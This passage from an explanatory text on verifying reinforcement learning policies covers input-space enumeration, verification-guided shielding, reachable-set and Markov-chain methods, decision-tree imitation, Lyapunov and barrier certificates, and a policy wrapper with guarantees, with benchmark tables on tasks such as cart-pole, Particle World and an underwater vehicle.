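An exact method keeps splitting the box until each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and it must verify every piece separately. The problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and this is generally thought to be much harder than finding one. The survey reports that exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds for a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, while approximate methods covered about 90% of the unsafe region in under 13 seconds.

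The 2023 paper's approximate method, ε-ProVe, replaces proof with sampling. It runs the network on n random inputs from a region. If all are safe or all are unsafe, it labels the region accordingly. Otherwise it splits the region and repeats the process, down to a minimum size. The formula for clean episodes gives the number of samples needed. For example, 299 safe samples in a row show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of a region is safe. Each sample takes only one run of the network rather than a whole simulated episode.

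Enumeration by splitting can produce an unmanageable number of small boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, reduce this number with RF-ProVe, which trains a set of decision trees on labelled inputs. Each branch of a tree ends in a box. If all the training inputs in a box have the desired label, RF-ProVe tests the box on n fresh samples, unless it already contains that many. It keeps the box only if every sample has that label. PREMAP, an older method, uses linear bounds instead of samples, so its regions contain no inputs with the wrong label.

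The survey of July 2026 gives these results for enumerating unsafe inputs:

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.37 s |
| Cart-pole | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cart-pole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.42 s |
| Lunar Lander | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| Lunar Lander | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |

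Coverage is the share of the unsafe region's volume that the method found, and error is the share of the returned volume that is safe. PREMAP and RF-ProVe stop when they reach a coverage the user chose, so the times and errors are more informative here than the coverage. Sampling was faster on both tasks, by a factor of 1.4 to 16, and introduced an error of at most 0.5%.

Each of these maps misses about a quarter of the unsafe volume, so an input outside the mapped regions is not necessarily safe. Someone who needs to know where a policy can be trusted should map the safe inputs instead and treat all others as potentially unsafe. Mislabelling an input is then more serious, because it means marking an unsafe input as safe.

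### A shield that works part-time

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues used a map of safe inputs to protect policies while they run. They trained more than 250 PPO policies on each of two navigation tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves around a simple two-dimensional arena. Mapless Navigation is close to the Turtlebot task, except that the robot can drive and turn at the same time. The policies' average success rate rose above 90% on both tasks, and the team selected the five best policies for each.

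The five Particle World policies succeeded in 91.3% to 97.3% of episodes and had no collisions in 100 random trials, but verification found inputs for each policy that would make it move into an obstacle. It also found unsafe inputs for the selected Mapless Navigation policies, and no policy in the whole collection was safe for every input.

A larger comparison, with and without protection, did record collisions. The five unprotected Particle World policies collided 0.21% to 0.62% of the time. If these are shares of episodes, even the worst policy would have about a 54% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, so the earlier lack of collisions was not surprising.

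A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any action that would break a stated rule. With a shield always switched on, none of the five policies collided. But the shield overrode only 5.3% to 11.0% of their actions, and checking all of them made the policies take 31 to 40 times as much computing time. Corsi and colleagues therefore switch the shield on only where the policy might need it:

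1. Before the policy is put to use, ε-ProVe divides the input space into regions that are probably safe and regions that are not.
2. Marabou checks each probably safe region. If it finds a counterexample, the region joins the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 per policy in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. This may add some safe inputs, which does no harm beyond extra checks.
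4. While the policy runs, a quick test determines whether the current input lies in an unsafe region, and the shield checks the action only if it does.

Compressing the list of unsafe regions into a short logical formula was also tried, but using the formula was slightly slower than using the list. The table shows the range across the five policies for each task, with computing time given as a multiple of the policy's time without a shield.

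| Task | Share of steps with shield on | Time, always on | Time, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 28.6% to 44.5% | 31.1 to 40.0 | 13.1 to 21.5 |
| Mapless Navigation | 1.3% to 61.7% | 4.4 to 4.8 | 1.5 to 3.6 |

Preparation took about two hours per Particle World policy on a computing cluster, nearly all of it for Marabou's checks. For Mapless Navigation, the team skipped those checks to save time, so unsafe inputs may remain in regions where the shield is off. As in the Turtlebot study, the queries typically counted a violation only if the wrong action scored highest by a set margin, so the shield could miss some narrower violations.

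The shield also needs rules that cover the danger. In Mapless Navigation, an obstacle can stand between two laser beams, where the robot cannot detect it, so a policy that obeys every rule could still hit it. When the shield replaces an action, the new action is safe under the rules but may not be a good way to reach the target.

### Does an unsafe input mean that the policy will fail?

Nearly all the navigation policies had unsafe inputs, but they reached their targets in more than 90% of episodes. An unsafe input causes a failure only if the policy encounters it and the bad action does harm that later actions can't undo.

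A box may contain inputs that could never occur. In Particle World, the policy receives eight numbers: the agent's distance to the nearest obstacle in four directions, the agent's position and the target's position. The arena has one of five fixed layouts, so the layout and the agent's position together determine the four distances. The published queries cover the whole input space, where most combinations of position and distances are impossible, so a counterexample may describe a situation that cannot arise in any of the five layouts.

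Other inputs are possible, but the policy never reaches them. A Turtlebot moves 5 centimetres at a time, so it can drive to within 0.185 metres of an obstacle straight ahead only from at most 0.235 metres away. A policy that always turns away before that point would not get within 0.185 metres by driving straight at an obstacle, even if it would crash when placed there. It might still get that close if someone put an obstacle in its path, or if a turn revealed one that had been hidden between two beams.

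Whether a policy can recover from a bad action depends on the task. If a cart-pole policy pushes the wrong way while the pole is almost upright, an opposite push at the next step largely cancels the mistake. Amir and colleagues chose their distances so that recovery would be impossible. If the robot drives forward from within 0.185 metres of an obstacle, it collides by the next step at the latest, because even turning on the spot would make it hit the obstacle. The loops in their study are permanent only because they ran every policy deterministically. A PPO or Reinforce policy that sampled its actions, as in training, would eventually leave the loop.

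The rule being checked may also be too strict. Reluplex found that 35 of the 36 ACAS Xu networks tested could score "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. This was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the danger has passed.

The Particle World results show that the rate of unsafe decisions can differ greatly from the rate of failures. The shield overrode at least 5.3% of each policy's actions, but without it the policies collided at most 0.62% of the time. The shield's rules may have been stricter than necessary, or a policy may have kept attempting the same forbidden move after each override. The collisions show that the policies sometimes reached dangerous inputs on their own. But the verifier gave all five policies the same verdict, although the worst collided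 about three times as often as the best. Measuring the volume of the unsafe region would not give a failure rate either, because a policy visits some parts of the input space far more often than others.

Safe individual decisions do not guarantee a safe episode either. Of the 28 Turtlebot policies that passed all three collision checks, 26 could get stuck turning on the spot, although no single turn broke a rule. According to the 2026 survey, small errors can also build up over a long episode until the policy reaches an unsafe state, even if each decision is robust when checked separately. Ruling out such a buildup requires a model of how each action changes the next input.

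## Formal verification of whole trajectories

Suppose a cart-pole policy keeps the pole upright but lets the cart drift 0.01 units to the right at every step. No single push looks wrong, so a verifier that checks one decision at a time could approve them all, yet the cart leaves its range after about 240 steps. To rule out such a failure, a proof has to follow the policy and the environment together, as a closed loop. Besides the network, it needs:

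- a model of the dynamics, which gives the next state for every state and action, or at least a set that contains it;
- a set of starting states;
- a set of unsafe states;
- a horizon, which is the number of steps the proof covers and can be unlimited.

The proof then shows that no trajectory from any of the starting states reaches an unsafe state within the horizon. This includes rare starting states that statistical tests could miss because they check only a sample. But the proof holds only for the modelled dynamics, so it may not apply to the real cart if the cart has friction and the model doesn't.

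### Reachable sets

The reachable set at step t contains every state the closed loop could be in after t steps. Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so verifiers compute over-approximations, often boxes. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe up to the horizon. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the policy may never reach the unsafe states in it.

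The excess in one box carries over to the next. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes this compounding as a basic difficulty of closed-loop proofs. A one-dimensional example shows how fast the excess can grow. Let the next state be x + u, where the action is u = −0.5x, and let x start between −1 and 1. The true next state is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the interval halves at every step, and after ten steps x lies within 0.001 of zero.

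Now suppose the verifier first bounds the action, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and then adds that interval to the interval for x, giving a range from −1.5 to 1.5. To reach 1.5, the policy would have to choose u = 0.5 at x = 1, where it chooses −0.5. Each further step multiplies the width by 1.5. After ten steps the computed interval runs from about −58 to 58, which is 59,000 times too wide, and the verifier could not prove that x stays below 2. Everett notes that some published methods assumed the network could produce its most extreme outputs at every state.

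The remedy is to keep the action as a function of the state. For a neural network, the verifier can use linear bounds like those for single decisions. Suppose they show that u is always within 0.01 of −0.5x. If x is within w of zero, the next state is then within 0.5w + 0.01 of zero. The loop halves each old error while adding a new one, so the errors never add up to more than

0.01 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.02.

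After ten steps, the computed interval runs from about −0.021 to 0.021. The same allowance of 0.01 could also cover small errors in the dynamics model.

This works because the closed loop is stable. If the loop has a positive Lyapunov exponent, the true reachable set grows too, and tighter bounds cannot shrink it. For a loop as sensitive as Young and Pugeault's SAC humanoid before GIFT, even an exact calculation from a tiny box of initial states could soon give a very large set.

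Another remedy is to split the starting set into pieces and follow each separately. In the example, 58 pieces would be enough to keep the crude method's result within the original interval after ten steps. With four state variables that behaved the same way, it would take 58⁴ boxes, or about 11 million. Verifiers are therefore designed to split only where it helps. One method that Everett describes first runs random samples through the network to find a range of outputs that occur. It stops splitting a piece once its computed outputs lie within the sampled range, since further splitting could not tighten the overall result.

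### Several steps in one query

Joining several copies of the network, as in the Turtlebot's loop checks, lets a verifier for single decisions check a short sequence of steps. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, automated this in a tool called whiRL. For a horizon of k steps, it asks whether there are inputs x₁ to xₖ that satisfy

I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and (B(x₁) or … or B(xₖ)).

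Here I defines the permitted starting points, T defines which inputs can follow which, and B defines the bad situations. The verifier Marabou then searches for a solution. If none exists, the policy is safe for k steps.

T may allow extra next inputs that the environment would never produce. A proof is then still valid, but a counterexample may contain an impossible step. The computation needed to answer the query rises steeply with k, because k copies of a network with n ReLU units have up to 2ᵏⁿ combinations of active and inactive units.

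Eliyahu and colleagues tested Aurora, a policy that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its inputs are 30 numbers describing recent delays and packet losses, and its network has only 48 units. Marabou did not support Aurora's tanh units, so the team replaced them with ReLU units and retrained the network, which then earned similar rewards.

whiRL checked, among other things, whether Aurora could get stuck in a loop, where its inputs return to an earlier value without it having taken the right action in between. When packet losses stay high, Aurora should eventually send more slowly, and whiRL proved that no loop of up to eight steps breaks this rule. The queries took seconds for up to three steps, hours for seven or eight, and more than the 24-hour limit for nine. When the network is in excellent condition, Aurora should eventually send faster, but whiRL found a two-step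 loop that breaks this rule, in which Aurora kept lowering its rate until it reached the minimum and then stayed there.

More training of the same kind did not make Aurora obey more rules. After the first of seven training episodes, it already obeyed all the rules it would obey at the end, and it broke the others at every stage. The team suspects that the reward penalised some kinds of bad behaviour heavily and others hardly at all.

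### The Markov chain of a policy

When chance affects the outcome, a proof can bound the probability of failure. Once a policy is frozen, each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities, which makes the closed loop a Markov chain. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

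P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) T(s, a, s′).

A program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the whole Markov chain formed by the policy and its environment. Deep statistical model checking instead estimates this probability by simulating episodes.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built a Markov chain by starting at the initial state and querying the network for its action probabilities in every state the policy could reach. The method uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size hardly matters. They trained PPO on simplified versions of Atari games and on a grid world. In Freeway, the chicken crossed the road safely with a probability of 0.7. The chain had 496 states, and computing this result took 11 seconds.

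In Crazy Climber, where a climber must avoid falling objects, the policy's safety depended on how it was run. The probability of ever being hit was 0 when the policy always took its most likely action, but 1 when it sampled its actions, as PPO does in training. Because the calculation had no time limit, even a 0.1% risk at every step would make an eventual hit certain, so a probability of 1 doesn't mean that the climber is hit quickly. The sampled version also had 40,960 states instead of 8,192 and took about 22 minutes to verify instead of two and a half.

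Cart-pole has infinitely many states, so nobody can list them all. In 2020, Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, grouped the states into boxes. Their method has four steps:

1. Split each box until the network provably takes the same action everywhere in each piece, or until the pieces reach a minimum size.
2. Use interval arithmetic to calculate a box that contains every state the piece could lead to.
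3. Repeat from the new boxes until the horizon.
4. Have a model checker calculate the highest probability of failure, assuming that the true state is always in the worst part of its box.

The result is an upper bound on the real failure probability. Bacci and Parker trained DQN policies to balance a pendulum, which has two state variables, and a cart-pole, which has four. To add randomness, they made each action take effect twice with probability 0.2. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the bound was zero, which proves that no failure can occur from there within the horizon.

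The horizon was only seven steps, yet verification took about 50 minutes and 160,000 boxes for the pendulum, and 30 minutes and 75,000 boxes for the cart-pole. With the usual cart-pole physics, seven steps last 0.14 seconds. Even a policy that always pushed left would have the pole within bounds at the end, so the guarantee is weak evidence that a policy can balance a pole.

Robots often have no formal model. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Dong, Zhao and Huang instead estimated a Markov chain from recorded runs. Its states are levels of risk, such as being 1 to 2 metres or 2 to 3 metres from an obstacle, and its transition probabilities come from counting how often the robot moved from one level to another. The model checker's arithmetic is exact, but its result is still an estimate because the chain is estimated from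 data. The chain also treats a robot moving towards an obstacle the same as one moving away from it at the same distance, although their risks differ.

### Weighting local proofs by how often they apply

A proof for one small region of starts says nothing about the others, while a count of sampled episodes says nothing certain about any region. A method from 2022 combines the two. Dong, Zhao and colleagues, in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, divide the starting states into small regions, try to prove each one safe, and estimate the failure probability as

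p ≈ Σ wᵢfᵢ,

where wᵢ is the estimated share of episodes that start in region i, and fᵢ is 0 if the reachable sets from that region avoid every unsafe state and 1 if they do not.

They applied the method to a small underwater robot with a DDPG policy that steers it into a docking frame. To compute reachable sets, they adapted POLAR, which describes each quantity as a polynomial of the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error. The polynomial preserves the dependence between state and action. After 50 steps, the original POLAR's bounds were already so loose that its reachable sets covered both safe and unsafe areas. The adapted version approximates a ReLU unit only when the unit could be either active or inactive, and otherwise computes it exactly. This gave tighter bounds in a 200-step comparison, but they restarted the interval at every step, so the comparison does not show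 how the error builds up over 200 steps.

They then sampled 500 starts in a real water tank. The method rated the policy as less reliable than ordinary testing of single points did. This is expected because a region counts as unsafe if even one of its points might be, or if the bounds are too loose to tell. The overall figure is not a proof, because the regions are sampled and their weights are estimated. It also relies on a model of how the robot moves through water.

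### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Sometimes it is easier to verify an imitation of a policy than the policy itself. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network policy. It runs the current tree on the task, records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on all the data so far. States where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return get more weight in training.

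Each branch of the tree ends in a box of states with a single action, so a verifier can work through the boxes without bounding a neural network. Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to obtain one tree that provably never loses a simplified game of Pong and another that is provably stable on cart-pole. The trees performed as well as the networks they copied.

The proof covers only the tree. The original network may behave differently in some states, so the guarantee applies only if the user runs the tree instead. Trees also work best for tasks with a few meaningful inputs, because a tree that tested individual pixels of a camera image would need to be very large.

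### Certificates for unlimited time

Following a set of states forward step by step covers an infinite number of steps only if a later set fits inside an earlier one. In the one-dimensional example, every x between −1 and 1 leads to a next state between −0.51 and 0.51, including the allowance of 0.01, so the state can never leave the original interval. Such a set is called an invariant. According to Gross and Spieker, a 2021 method by Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker was the first to prove that a neural network policy keeps a system in a safe region for unlimited time.

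A barrier function B expresses the same idea in a formula. B is at most 0 at every permitted start and positive at every unsafe state, and no single step takes it from 0 or below to above 0. In the example, B(x) = |x| − 1 works if states beyond 2 in either direction are unsafe.

A Lyapunov function can prove both that the system stays safe and that it settles down. It is a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. With u = −0.5x, the function V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so x must approach zero. If the action can be off by 0.01, V still falls whenever x is more than 0.02 from zero, so x ends up within 0.02 of the target.

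Both kinds of function turn a question about whole trajectories into one about a single step, which the verifier has to answer for every state in a region. Finding a suitable function is difficult. Engineers can write one down for simple systems, but for others they train a second neural network to serve as the function and then have to verify that network too. Marzari and colleagues write in their survey that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

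Most of these certificates are for controllers that researchers trained to be certified. In 2024, for example, Lujie Yang and colleagues trained neural network controllers together with Lyapunov functions and verified them with α,β-CROWN, for tasks that included a pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor. A downloaded policy comes with no Lyapunov function, and one may not exist. If the policy sometimes falls after starting in a given region, no valid certificate exists for that region.

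### A wrapper for unverified policies

In November 2026, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, published a way to obtain a guarantee without analysing the policy at all. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, combines a trained policy with a fallback controller that already has a proven ability to reach a goal and stay there. It also uses the critic from the policy's training. At each step it decides who is in control:

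1. If the state is already in the goal region, the fallback acts.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's value for the current state beats the stored record by at least a threshold ν, the trained policy acts and the new value becomes the record.
3. Otherwise, the trained policy still acts with a probability that shrinks over time, for example 0.95ᵗ at step t.
4. In all other cases, the fallback acts.

The name stands for "critic as Lyapunov function", because a rising critic value takes the place of a falling V. The proof holds even if the critic is inaccurate, as long as its values have an upper limit, which the wrapper can enforce by capping them. Each use of step 2 raises the record by at least ν, so step 2 can be used only finitely many times. The probabilities in step 3 add up to a finite total (20 for 0.95ᵗ), so with probability 1 that step also hands over control only finitely often. After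 the last handover, the fallback stays in control and takes the system to the goal.

By the theorem, if the fallback approaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from every state, so does the combination. This holds for any trained policy, even a useless one, because the guarantee comes entirely from the fallback. If the user has only tested the fallback, the guarantee is no stronger than the test.

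The theorem also gives no deadline for reaching the goal. In the pendulum experiment, ν was 0.0155 and the critic's upper limit was 0. If the critic's first value were −200, the record could rise by ν almost 13,000 times before reaching that limit, but an episode lasts only 200 steps. A second theorem, which requires stronger assumptions, gives probabilities of reaching the goal by a given time, but the experiments did not rely on it.

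Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks: a pendulum, a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down, an underwater vehicle that has to reach an opening, and a mobile robot that can pick up a treasure on the way to its goal. They used PPO for the first two and TD3 for the others, and ran 100 episodes for each result. The table shows mean returns for well-trained policies and, in brackets, the share of episodes that ended in the goal region. The wrapper uses its recommended setting. The policies in the last column were trained with PPO or TD3 and an added penalty for missing the goal, with the penalty's strength adjusted automatically during training.

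| Task | Fallback alone | Trained policy alone | Wrapper | Trained with goal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 (100%) | −341 (77%) | −203 (100%) | −274 (100%) |
| Cart-pole swing-up | −763 (100%) | −625 (92%) | −481 (100%) | −557 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 (100%) | −539 (100%) | −498 (100%) | −577 (100%) |

On the treasure task, the wrapper raised the fallback's return from −30 to 33 and still reached the goal every time. However, the fallback chose most of the actions, between 83% and 85% on the three tasks in the table and 56% on the treasure task.

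With badly trained policies, the wrapper in this setting still always reached the goal, but its return could be much lower than that of the fallback alone. For the underwater vehicle, the return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback. With settings that gave the trained policy more control, the system often ran out of time before reaching the goal. With a weak pendulum policy, the most permissive setting reached it in only 2% of episodes. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the system eventually reaches the goal.

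A policy can also reach the goal but behave unsafely on the way. The wrapper has no mechanism for preventing collisions or keeping the system within limits, and Malaniya and colleagues state that their results do not establish either property.

### Wrapping a policy or training it for verification

The alternative is to plan for a proof before training starts. Experience with whiRL suggests that design choices such as using ReLU units and avoiding inputs with complicated dependencies on one another make the policy easier to verify. Using a small network and training the policy together with a certificate also help. The resulting proof covers the network itself, which can then run without a fallback, and it can cover both safety along the trajectory and arrival at the goal. But this approach requires a model of the dynamics that a verifier can handle, and it usually means giving up the existing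 policy.

The wrapper keeps the existing policy and needs no model while it runs. However, someone must first design a fallback and prove that it works, and the proof normally needs a model. The approach therefore suits tasks that already have a safe but slow controller. It offers little for a humanoid if no known controller provably keeps it from falling.

Malaniya and colleagues did not compare the wrapper with policies trained for verification. Training with a goal penalty is a weaker substitute, because it encourages a policy to reach the goal but does not prove that it will. Early in training, policies trained this way reached the goal in 0% of pendulum episodes and 1% of underwater episodes. By the end, they reached it in at least 99% of episodes on all four tasks. In these experiments, the wrapper's main advantages over them were therefore a higher return and a guarantee that did not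 depend on how well training had gone.

### How far the proofs reach

The closed-loop results for trained policies cover small systems or short periods:

| Work | Task | Size | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliyahu and colleagues | Internet sending rate | 30 inputs | 8 steps |
| Bacci and Parker | Pendulum | 2 state variables | 7 steps |
| Bacci and Parker | Cart-pole | 4 state variables | 7 steps |
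| Gross and Spieker | Grid world with moving obstacles | 15,625 states | 100 steps |
| Gross and Spieker | Simplified Crazy Climber | 40,960 states | Unlimited |

By comparison, the Control Suite's walker has 18 state variables and its episodes last 1,000 steps. Dividing each variable into ten ranges would give 10¹⁸ boxes. A method that follows only the reachable boxes needs far fewer, but that number still tends to grow quickly with the number of variables and steps. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues identify this growth as the main obstacle and note that the field has no standard benchmarks for proofs over several steps.

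Contact with the ground also makes verification harder. Suppose a foot is falling at 1 metre per second, and its height is known only to within a millimetre or two. In some possible states the foot has landed and stopped, while in others it is still falling at full speed. A single box that contains both cases must also contain every speed in between, so a small uncertainty about height becomes a large one about speed. Treating the cases separately avoids this, but a robot with four feet has 16 combinations of feet on and off the ground. If all four contacts are uncertain for ten steps, there are 16¹⁰ possible sequences, or about a trillion, even before accounting for whether each foot slips.

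Interval methods also need dynamics they can evaluate for a whole box of states at once, and Bacci and Parker restricted their method to such systems. But MuJoCo finds contact forces by solving an optimisation problem at every step, which is much harder to bound than a short formula. A verifier can use simpler equations instead, but the proof then applies only to those equations unless someone shows that their error is small enough for it to hold in the simulator or on the robot.
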